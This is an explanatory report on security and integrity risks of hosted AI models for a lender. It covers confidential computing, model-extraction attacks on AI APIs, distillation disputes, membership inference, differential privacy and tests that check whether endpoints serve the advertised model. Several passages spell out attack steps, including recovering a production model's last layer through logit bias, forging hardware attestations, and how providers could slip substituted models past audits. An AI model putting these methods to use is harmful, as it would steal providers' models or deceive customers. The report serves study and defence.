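A lender might avoid all these companies by running a model on its own machine. The cheapest suitable complete computer on Dragos's list is Nvidia's DGX Spark, at $6,950, but Dragos recommends that most teams self-host only for their most sensitive work. A careless owner can also expose such a machine to everyone. Zenity's *Scanning for AI* explains that servers for self-hosted models run on predictable network ports, often require no password, and let strangers see which models they offer. In *Silent Brothers* (2026), the security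 companies SentinelOne and Censys found about 175,000 different internet addresses in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for self-hosting. That is the total over 293 days, so fewer were reachable at any one time.

Strangers can use an open server's computing power for free, and a stolen cloud account also gives them access to the best commercial models. The security company Sysdig named this practice "LLMjacking" in 2024 and calculated that one observed attack could cost the victim more than $46,000 a day. The attackers in Dragos's experiment seem to have had the same plan, since they tried to switch on the models that AWS rents out. According to Cornelißen, Dragos says that some of the cheap capacity on reseller marketplaces runs on stolen keys. A lender that buys there may be sending its applications through a stolen account.

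### Confidential computing

Confidential computing tries to replace the provider's promise with hardware that prevents the provider from reading the data. It works in five steps:

1. **The processor encrypts its memory.** Data is readable inside the chip, but the chip encrypts whatever it writes to the memory modules, using a key that never leaves it. An administrator who copies the memory gets only ciphertext. Recent Nvidia GPUs have a similar mode, in which the processor and the GPU encrypt what they send each other.
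2. **The hardware measures the software.** As the protected system starts, the hardware computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the code it loads. Changing one line of the serving engine changes the fingerprint.
3. **The software creates a pair of keys.** It publishes one for encrypting messages and keeps the other, which decrypts them, in protected memory.
4. **The chip signs a statement.** This is the attestation. It contains the fingerprint, the public key and a random number that the customer has just sent, which prevents the provider from reusing an old statement.
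5. **The customer checks the statement and sends the data.** The customer verifies the signature with the chip maker's certificate and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software. If both are right, it encrypts the application with the public key, so that only the approved code can open it.

In symbols, the statement is

A = Sign(k, H(software) ‖ n ‖ p)

where k is the chip's secret signing key, H is the hash function, n is the customer's random number, p is the public key, and ‖ means that one item follows another.

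Attestation identifies the code but does not show that the code is safe. The signature is still valid even if the approved software logs every prompt, so someone also has to inspect the software.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It runs on Apple's own chips, and the protection covers the whole server. Apple records the fingerprint of every approved software version in a public log from which it cannot secretly remove entries. The user's device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in the log can decrypt it. Apple also publishes the software images for researchers to examine and pays them for finding serious flaws.

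Apple's server software is designed to delete each request after sending the answer. Administrators cannot log in remotely to look at the data, and each server discards the key to its data storage whenever it restarts. A relay run by another company hides the user's network address, which makes it hard to direct a particular person's requests to a tampered server. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware, because the company both makes the chips and runs the service.

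A well-built system of this kind would have stopped much of what Dragos found. A marketplace seller could not have logged readable prompts, and MiniMax would have had to include its link scanner in the approved software, where outsiders could find it. The system would not stop a bug in the approved engine from mixing up customers' requests, or hide the length and timing of messages. An aggregator that decrypts requests on the way could also still read the application. To prevent this, the lender's own software has to check the attestation and encrypt the text all the way to the model.

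### When the attacker owns the machine

The chip's signing key is the weak point, because anyone who obtains it can sign a statement about any software. Chuang, Seto, Berrios and colleagues (*TEE.fail*, 2025) extracted such keys from Intel servers. On AMD servers they extracted signing keys belonging to encryption software running in protected memory, but not the chip's own attestation key. They placed a device between a memory module and the motherboard and recorded the encrypted data passing through. The set-up cost less than $1,000.

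The attack works because these processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same location always produces the same ciphertext. The researchers could not read the memory directly, but they could see when values repeated. They worked out the signing key from the repetitions they saw while the processor computed a signature. With a key from an Intel machine, they could forge attestations that passed verification. A dishonest provider could use such a forgery to convince customers that a model was running in protected hardware, while running it on an ordinary server and reading their prompts. The researchers showed that the forgery also undermined Nvidia's protection for GPUs, which relies on the processor beside the GPU.

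Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to withstand physical attacks, and AMD said it planned no fix. The risk therefore depends on who has physical access to the machine. In a large data centre with guards and cameras, an employee would struggle to install the device unnoticed. A marketplace seller with a server at home could install it in private, and has a motive to do so if customers pay extra for confidentiality.

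A provider can also expose customers' data without any physical attack. Phala, which sells confidential computing, disclosed in November 2026 that an attacker had taken over one of its inference servers and could read requests during processing. Cornelißen reports that the server was running in production without its full security hardening. The exposure affected requests for one DeepSeek model that arrived through OpenRouter between 21 October and 8 November. If the missing protections were part of what the hardware measured, a customer checking the attestation could have refused to send data to that server. A lender that reaches the model through an aggregator usually leaves that check to the aggregator.

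## What outsiders can learn about the model and its training data by querying it

Confidential computing protects customers' data from the provider. A model's owner also has secrets, which anyone with an account can try to work out from the model's answers. Suppose the lender trains a small scoring model on its own past borrowers and lets loan brokers query it through a cloud service. A rival might want the model's parameters, or might settle for copying its behaviour by building a different model that gives similar answers. A neighbour might only want to know whether a certain person is among the past borrowers.

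People often call the first two "stealing the model", but they need different defences. Protecting the training records is a separate problem, because a model can still reveal whose data its developer used even when anyone can download its weights.

### Solving for the parameters

Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression. The model multiplies each of d features of the application, such as income, by a weight, adds a constant b, and turns the sum into a probability of default:

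p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here x is the list of features and w the list of weights. Anyone who knows p can reverse the formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and received p, so the only unknowns are the d weights and the constant. Each answer gives one linear equation, so d + 1 answers to suitably different applications are enough to solve for all of them.

Suppose the model uses only income and loan size, both in units of $10,000. A broker sends three invented applications:

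| Income | Loan | Probability returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2689 | −1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1824 | −1.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4502 | −0.2 |

The first row gives the constant, −1.0. Adding a unit of income lowers the result by 0.5, so the weight on income is −0.5. The same reasoning gives a weight of 0.8 on the loan. The broker can now score any application without paying, and a fraudster can calculate how much income to invent.

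In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) extracted logistic regressions this way with 41 queries on average. At Google's prices, an attack would have cost less than ten cents, regardless of how many records the owner had used for training. They also trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and at BigML, another cloud service, and attacked them as outsiders. Copying a logistic regression at Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. Copying a decision tree that BigML had trained on German credit records took 1,150 queries and under 11 minutes. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

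A decision tree sorts applications through a series of yes-or-no questions, so it has no equation to solve. The researchers used the confidence score returned with each prediction to recognise which branch an application had reached. They then changed one feature at a time to find the value at which the application moved to a different branch.

These attacks depend on precise scores. When the service returned only a label such as "flag" or "pass", the researchers could still build copies that matched the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Hiding the scores therefore makes extraction more expensive but doesn't prevent it. An attack that cost ten cents with scores would cost up to ten dollars without them.

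### One layer of a language model

Nobody has solved for a large language model's weights in this way. Such a model has billions of unknown weights in many layers, and its input is a string of tokens, which an attacker can't change by a tiny amount as they can an income. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) instead describes an attack on the last layer.

Before choosing a token, the model condenses the text so far into a list of h numbers, called the hidden state. The last layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary and h columns. It converts the hidden state g into a score for every token:

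z = W·g

The width of a model's hidden layer, h, is usually a few thousand, while GPT-4 has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. Each answer gives a score for every token, so it contains far more scores than the hidden state has numbers, and every list of scores is a mixture of the same h columns. If h were 2, anyone who had seen two lists that weren't multiples of each other could mix them to build every later one. An outsider can therefore find h by collecting lists until every new one is a mixture of earlier ones, then counting how many were needed.

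The attacker sends more random prompts than the model's largest plausible width and stacks the resulting scores in a matrix. Singular value decomposition then measures how much each independent direction contributes to the scores. The contributions drop sharply to the level of rounding errors after the hth direction, where h is the model's width. For Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the method estimated 2,047.

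OpenAI's service did not return all the scores. It gave the log probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let customers add a "bias" to the score of any token they chose. The researchers added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which lifted them into the top five beside R, the token that the model would otherwise have preferred. If y stands for the log probabilities returned, the original scores follow from

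z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Working through the vocabulary four tokens at a time gives every score relative to R. OpenAI allowed the team to try this on five of its models and confirmed that all five widths were right:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
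| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

The team did not recover the other layers and saw no obvious way to do so. They recovered even the last layer, W, only as W·G, where G is an unknown h × h matrix, because many different versions of W, combined with matching changes in the earlier layers, would produce exactly the same answers. In LLaMA 7B, which has 7 billion parameters, the last layer has 32,000 × 4,096 weights, or about 2% of the total, which is not enough to run a model.

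Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the stolen layer had no immediate practical use, although its width is a clue to the model's total size, which companies often keep secret. After the warning, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The changes also made the services somewhat less useful to customers who had used the same options for legitimate purposes.

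### Copying the behaviour

A competitor that wants a useful model rather than an exact copy can use distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the answers of another (the teacher). The competitor writes prompts, collects the teacher's answers, discards the bad ones and trains the student to produce the rest. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions.

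AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, describes a small case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

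The student model in such a project has its own weights rather than a copy of the teacher's, and may differ from the teacher in size and design. It learns mainly the skills that the prompts covered, and Reuters notes that distillation can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. But distillation works with plain text, so the measures that stopped the theft of the last layer don't prevent it, and a provider can't withhold the answers because they are the product it sells.

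### The accusations of 2026

On 23 February 2026 the US company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its model Claude. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) counts more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and the companies allegedly used resellers that spread requests over thousands of accounts. Anthropic traced the requests through network addresses, payment methods and other metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

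In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of what it called the largest distillation attack it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that Alibaba had not answered a request for comment. In July, Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of targeting Claude Fable 5 (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Researchers quickly objected that the evidence was missing, and some pointed to Moonshot's own technical innovations (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, 2026). OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distillation on 30 September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

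*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a US advisory published by the NSA, CISA and FBI on 8 September 2026, alleges that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai extracted billions of tokens from US models, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. It calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It also calls DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million misleading because that figure leaves out the cost of the data.

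China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes the ministry's argument that distillation is common practice and that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. However, a US official told Reuters that in private talks in July, Chinese officials had been open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. Distillation is not in itself illegal, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' answers to train competing models.

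Anthropic's account is the most detailed, and its counts are plausible because a provider can see who sends it which requests. But outsiders cannot check the logs, and exact counts are harder because one of the resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. The advisory gives little evidence that readers can check, and one detail is wrong or badly worded. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic did not release that model until September 2025.

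Even with perfect logs, an investigator could establish only that a company collected another model's answers, not how much they improved its own model. A US official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle this, someone would have to train the same model with and without the disputed answers and compare the results.

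### How providers look for distillation

When someone collects a model's outputs to train another model (distillation), each request looks like any other. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns, such as variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. It also watches for prompts that ask the model to write out its reasoning step by step, because that text is valuable for training. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to look for new accounts that immediately use as much as they can, and to share information with one another, because distillers spread their requests over many services.

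The lender's ordinary traffic shares some of these signs, because it sends the same instruction thousands of times and always uses the same skill. Its single account and steady payment history would normally clear it of suspicion, but a provider may not see them if the requests come through an aggregator, since the agencies note that aggregators hide information about their users. The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers, so a wrongly suspected lender might reject good applicants because of altered answers and never find out why.

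### Finding out who was in the training data

In membership inference, an attacker who has a record and access to a model tries to work out whether the record was in the model's training data. The answer can itself be sensitive. If a lender trained a model only on borrowers who had defaulted, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was in the training data would know that the neighbour had defaulted.

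Membership inference attacks work because models often fit their training data too closely and give more confident answers about records they have seen. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that the attacker trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target, some with a given record and some without it. The attacker can then compare the two groups' responses and look for the same difference in the target's answers. Shokri and colleagues, who introduced the attack in 2017, tried it on models that Google's and Amazon's services had trained on 10,000 shopping records each. Their median accuracy was 94% against Google's models and 74% against Amazon's, compared with 50% for guessing.

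Large language models are harder targets. Their developers train them on far more text and usually show them each passage only a few times, so each passage affects the model less. *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether earlier attacks did poorly only because they were too weak. It used a stronger attack that required training many reference models, with up to a billion parameters, which few real attackers could afford. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, this attack would still identify the training text less than 70% of the time in realistic settings.

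Some earlier attacks only appeared to detect whether a document was in the training data. Researchers often used older documents as examples of training data and newer ones as examples of unseen text. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) points out that an attack can then score well by detecting differences between old and new writing instead of membership in the training data. A sound test randomly divides similar documents, before training, into those the model will train on and those it won't.

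The same survey finds that attacks are markedly more effective against fine-tuned models, which a company has trained further on a smaller dataset of its own. A lender would probably adapt a language model to its past applications this way. In one test in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026), the best attack identified 5.3% of the training records while wrongly flagging 1% of the records that were not used in training. Most of the attacks compared found less than 3% of the training records.

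How much a membership inference attack reveals depends on what share of the people tested are in the training data. If an attacker tests 10,000 people and 100 of them are in the data, the best attack would correctly name about 5 and wrongly name 99, so most of the people it named would not be in the data. If half of the 10,000 were in the data, it would name about 265 correctly and 50 wrongly, so most of its identifications would be correct.

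A stolen copy of a model can reduce the number of queries needed to attack its training data. Tramèr and colleagues extracted a face-recognition model with 41,216 queries and then used their copy to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40 people in its training data. Without the copy, they would have needed about 800,000 queries.

### Differential privacy and the limit it sets

A developer cannot test every possible attack, including those that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy limits them all in advance by limiting how much any one record can affect the trained model. It requires an element of chance in training, so that the same data can lead to different models. Let M(D) be the model that results from the data D, and let D′ be the same data with one record added or removed. Training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

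P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities may differ, and smaller values give stronger privacy. The number δ (delta) allows a small exception to this limit and should be tiny.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Suppose that D contains a certain borrower's record and D′ does not. Let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to say that the borrower was in the data. If the owner trained on D, the attacker is right to say so, and the left-hand probability is the true positive rate. If the owner trained on D′, the attacker is wrong, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate. Therefore

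true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

With ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who accepts a false positive rate of 1% can find at most about 2.7% of the training records, because the true positive rate can be at most e^ε (about 2.718) times the false positive rate. This limit holds even if the attacker has unlimited computing power and knows every other record. A successful attack can therefore disprove a company's privacy claim. If an attack reliably found 5.3% of the records at the same false positive rate, ε would have to be at least ln 5.3, or about 1.7, ignoring the negligible δ.

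At high values of ε this formula allows more than 100%, and a second limit takes over. Applying the definition to the cases where the attacker says "not in the data", and ignoring δ, gives

true positive rate ≤ 1 − (1 − false positive rate) / e^ε

To train a model privately, developers usually cap the influence of each example on every update of the weights and then add random noise. Both steps make the model less accurate. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measured the loss on Google's Gemma 2 2B, with one test in which the model sorts news by topic (AG) and another in which it judges whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI). The table sets those scores, out of 1, beside the tighter of the two limits:

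| Training | Most records an attacker can find at 1% false positives | AG | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not private | 100% | 0.926 | 0.872 |
| ε = 8 | 99.97% | 0.874 | 0.796 |
| ε = 5 | 99.3% | 0.872 | 0.792 |
| ε = 3 | 20% | 0.871 | 0.789 |

Almost all of the drop in test scores comes with the step to ε = 8, which guarantees almost nothing because a nearly perfect attack is still possible in theory. Known attacks are far less successful, so ε = 8 may well help in practice. Going on to ε = 3 lowers each score by less than one more percentage point and provides a real guarantee. The newer and smaller Gemma 3 1B showed the same pattern. Average scores can also hide larger losses for small groups of people.

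Differential privacy reduces a model's performance more when it covers all of the training. In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy at ε = 2, which limits an attacker to a true positive rate of about 7.4% at a false positive rate of 1%. Google judged its performance comparable to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

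The guarantee covers one record, which for VaultGemma is a passage of 1,024 tokens. A person who appears in several records has less protection, because the values of ε add up. If a borrower applied to the lender three times and the lender trained with ε = 1 per application, the borrower's ε is 3, and the limit on an attack's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1% rises from 2.7% to 20%.

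## Whether customers get the model they pay for

A customer who pays for one model may be getting answers from another. The lender chose its model after testing it on old applications whose outcomes it knew. If the provider runs a different model, those results no longer apply.

For a hosted model, integrity means that the endpoint runs the advertised model with the advertised settings. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a customer can't test this by looking for identical answers. The requirement has to be about probabilities. Let P(y | x) be the probability that the advertised model answers prompt x with text y, and Q(y | x) the probability that the endpoint does. Integrity holds if, for every x and y,

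Q(y | x) = P(y | x)

Suppose the lender sends the same application on Monday and Tuesday and gets "pass", then "flag". There are at least five possible explanations:

| Cause | What happened | Broken promise? |
|---|---|---|
| Model substitution | The provider sent the request to a cheaper model | Yes |
| Undisclosed quantization | The provider ran the right model at lower precision than advertised | Yes |
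| Announced update | The provider replaced the model and told customers | Not if the contract allows it |
| Accidental fault | A bug changed the answer | Yes, but not deliberately |
| Randomness | The right model happened to choose differently | No |

The lender sees the same two words in every case.

### Different answers at temperature zero

The lender may get different decisions on the same application from a commercial language model service, even with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how randomly the serving engine picks each token, using the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. At zero, the engine always picks the most likely one. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why commercial services still give varying answers at this setting.

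The variation starts with rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each 0.4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. A GPU adds long lists of numbers, and the order can depend on how many requests it is processing together in a batch. Willison (2025) quotes the main conclusion, that batch size varies as the load on the server varies.

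The lender's answer therefore depends slightly on how busy other customers are. This rarely matters when one token is much more likely than the rest, but it can decide the result when "flag" and "pass" are almost tied, as they may be for a borderline applicant. Thinking Machines released code that does the arithmetic the same way for every batch size, which removes this source of variation.

### Quantization and updates

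Quantization saves enough money that a dishonest provider might be tempted to use it secretly, but honest providers use it too. Cloudflare openly describes storing GLM-5.2's weights in four bits instead of eight, which shrinks them from 705 to 421 gigabytes and makes decoding 55% faster for a single request. It uses the four-bit weights for decode and the eight-bit weights for prefill, so both contribute to the same answer.

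Cloudflare calls the two versions indistinguishable in quality. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the score fell from 94.39% to 93.56%, a difference of 11 problems that could easily be due to chance. But many answers can change even when the average barely does. The score would fall by the same amount if the model newly failed 40 problems and newly solved 29. Similarly, a quantized model could flag the same number of the lender's applicants as before but flag different people.

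An update can also change a model's answers without making it worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, a 2023 paper by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, compared the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In one test, the models had to say whether numbers were prime, and the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor later pointed out that all of them were. The March version almost always said yes and the June version almost always said no, without really checking, so the share of correct answers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. Many readers mistook this drop for a large decline in GPT-4's ability.

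The study also counted code as a failure if it did not run exactly as returned, and the June version had begun adding formatting marks around its code. Such a change can break a customer's software, but it is not a loss of ability. The lender can guard against both problems by requesting a dated version of the model, where the provider offers one, and by rerunning a fixed set of old loan applications from good and bad payers after every update.

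### Comparing two sets of answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) proposes a statistical test for the integrity requirement. The customer collects answers to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted source, then tests whether both sets could come from the same distribution. For an open model, the trusted source can be the published weights. For a closed model, the customer can use the endpoint's earlier answers, which can reveal a change but can't show whether the original model was the right one.

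The test measures the distance between the two sets with a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = E[k(y, y′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2 · E[k(y, z)]

Here y and y′ are two trusted answers to a prompt, z and z′ are two answers from the endpoint, E is the average, and k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If both sources run the same model, answers match across the two sets as often as within each set, and the MMD is zero.

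Suppose the genuine model flags a borderline application 30% of the time and the endpoint's model flags it 50%. Two answers from the genuine model match with probability 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58. Two answers from the endpoint match with probability 0.5, as do one answer from the genuine model and one from the endpoint. The MMD is 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08.

In a small sample, chance alone can produce a distance that large. To check for this, the customer can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times and recalculate the MMD each time. If the original MMD is higher than 95% of the shuffled ones, the test flags the endpoint. An endpoint serving the correct model has a 5% chance of being flagged.

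Gao and her colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves, using 25 prompts that each asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia passage. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the test's median power, or probability of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit versions. They then tested 31 endpoints from the summer of 2024, through which nine providers offered four of Meta's Llama models. Each endpoint cost less than a dollar to test. The test flagged 11. If all 31 had served Meta's models unaltered, a 5% false alarm rate would have produced one or two flags.

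The 11 endpoints gave different answers from Meta's weights, but the test cannot show why. A provider might have quantized the model, added a watermark to its text or set up the software incorrectly. Some endpoints differed more from the genuine model than a completely different model would have.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found the test less reliable. It detected quantized versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time, and usually only about 5% of the time, which is no better than flagging endpoints at random. Copies of the same model could also look quite different when providers used different serving software.

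A dishonest provider might also notice the repeated prompts and send only those to the genuine model. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) avoid this by asking the endpoint each question only once. They use ordinary prompts and collect many answers to each from a trusted copy of the model. They score each answer by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its own tokens fall, then rank the endpoint's answer among the trusted ones by score. If the models are the same, every rank is equally likely, so about a tenth of the endpoint's answers should fall in the top tenth. With the same number of paid requests, this test detected quantization, fine-tuning and substitution more often than the MMD test.

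### When only some requests go to a cheaper model

A provider is harder to catch if it sends only some requests to a cheaper model. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) call this dilution and describe IRIS, an audit for it that asks the endpoint for random digits or bits. Language models are bad at producing random strings, and their biases differ from model to model. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at its lowest reasoning setting, began 41% of its digit strings with 274.

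IRIS looks for tells, which are answers that would be very unusual from the advertised model. If a fraction q of the cheaper model's answers are tells, each request has a probability of at least εq of producing one. The probability that m requests produce none is at most (1 − εq)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εqm). To keep the risk of missing the dilution below δ, the customer needs

m = ln(1/δ) / (εq)

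In one test, Zhang and colleagues replaced a small 16-bit Qwen3 model with a four-bit version and asked it for 16 random bits. The chance of detecting the swap from one four-bit response, q, was 0.42. If a provider swaps the model on a tenth of requests and the customer accepts a 5% risk of missing it, the number of requests needed is m = 2.996 / 0.042 ≈ 71.3, which rounds up to 72.

A test of 72 requests works only if the genuine model almost never produces a tell. If 5% of its answers were tells, 72 requests to an honest endpoint would produce at least one about 97% of the time. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm below 5%, fewer than one in 1,400 genuine answers may be a tell, and establishing that takes more than 3,000 answers from the genuine model. The customer could instead check whether tells make up more than the expected 5% of answers, but that would take about 500 requests.

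Zhang and colleagues also mixed real answers from 17 commercial models. With 80 requests, a version of IRIS that counts telltale signs caught 85% of cases in which 30% of answers came from another model. It caught only 30% of cases when the share was 10%. It wrongly flagged 1.7% of streams with no substituted answers. These figures exclude 54 of the 272 pairs of models, many of them close relatives, because their answers were too hard to tell apart.

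They then compared real providers offering the same open models through OpenRouter, and could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs of providers. The providers in a pair often advertised different precisions, so a difference in their answers did not break a promise. But two providers that both advertised eight-bit versions of Mistral Nemo were also perfectly distinguishable, probably because of differences in their software.

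Resellers sometimes substitute a completely different model. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 11 of 24 resellers' endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint advertised as GPT-5 appeared to run GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But all nine OpenAI models that Wang's team tested through OpenRouter matched those on OpenAI's own service.

### How hidden prompts cause false accusations

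Many providers add a system prompt, which is text placed before the customer's own. It changes the wording of the model's answers but not its weights, so a customer who tests for substitution by comparing wording can wrongly conclude that an honest provider has swapped the model.

Wang and colleagues tested five open models by adding a single space, a short sentence or a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens to the input. They never changed the weights, so every alarm was false. The MMD test raised a false alarm in 10 of the 15 cases, and the rank-based test in 8. Adding just the space made the MMD test reject three of the five models. Such additions are common. Of the 75 OpenRouter endpoints the team scanned, 44% did not follow the model's official prompt format.

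The team's own test, AgentProv, identifies a model by the tools it chooses rather than by its wording. It offers the model several tools that would do the same job, such as three email services, and records its choices over 20 tasks with 50 attempts at each. Like the two older tests, AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs of different models, but it raised only one false alarm in the 15 hidden-prompt cases. It is weak against dilution, however, and accepted an endpoint as GPT-4o when half of the requests went to GPT-4o and half to the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

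Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, instead keep the comparison of wording but allow for the many legitimate ways to run a model. They feed each answer to a trusted copy and calculate how surprising its tokens are:

z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

For each token, s is the surprise (the negative logarithm of its probability), H is the expected surprise at that point and σ² is the variance. A different temperature or system prompt tends to shift all the z scores together, so the test first adjusts the temperature in the formula until the scores average about zero. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3, and flags the endpoint only if there are more of them than the genuine model would normally produce under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

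The team collected 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints it classed as honest. With 200 requests per audit, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9% at each of these endpoints. The test caught 10% dilution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The MMD and rank-based tests, adjusted to allow for the same configurations, never caught it in the settings where the team compared the tests. An audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes on a GPU.

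The test still often failed to detect substitution with the previous release of the same model. In one setting, it caught this at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests. An endpoint that openly added its own system prompt also failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with longer ones. The endpoints labelled "honest" may not all be honest, because the team relied on providers' documentation and a short check of the temperature setting. If one of them was secretly diluting its model, the low alarm rate there means the test missed it.

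The lender may care about a hidden prompt even if the weights are right, because an instruction to be cautious could make the model flag more applicants. The lender can check for a hidden prompt by counting the tokens in its own request and comparing the total with the number on the bill. If the bill consistently shows more tokens, that suggests someone has added text.

### Three faults at Anthropic

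Customers can also get worse answers when nobody intended to change the model. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude began complaining about its quality. Anthropic closed its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September and published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which traces the problem to three overlapping bugs.

From 5 August, Anthropic's system mistakenly sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for texts of up to a million tokens. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the system distributed traffic made the problem worse, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of people using the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. Customers who bought access through Amazon's or Google's cloud were less affected, with at most 0.18%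 of requests misrouted on Amazon's and less than 0.0004% on Google's.

**Corrupted output.** On 25 August, Anthropic misconfigured its servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The servers then sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain Thai or Chinese characters, or code might contain obvious errors. The problem affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

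**Missing tokens.** The TPUs did some calculations in 16 bits and others in 32, so different parts of the system could compute different most likely tokens, and the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the candidates. Anthropic had worked around this in December 2024. In late August 2025 it rewrote the code and removed the workaround, which exposed a second bug, in a fast, approximate method of finding the most likely tokens. For certain batch sizes the method returned completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

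Anthropic's evaluations missed these problems partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake and still reaches a good answer. The evaluations were also too noisy. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, a test of 1,000 questions sends about eight there, and even if all eight answers were wrong, the score would fall by only 0.8 points. Privacy rules kept engineers from reading most of the bad conversations that users had not reported. The missing-token bug was especially hard to find because the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time, which also happens with ordinary randomness.

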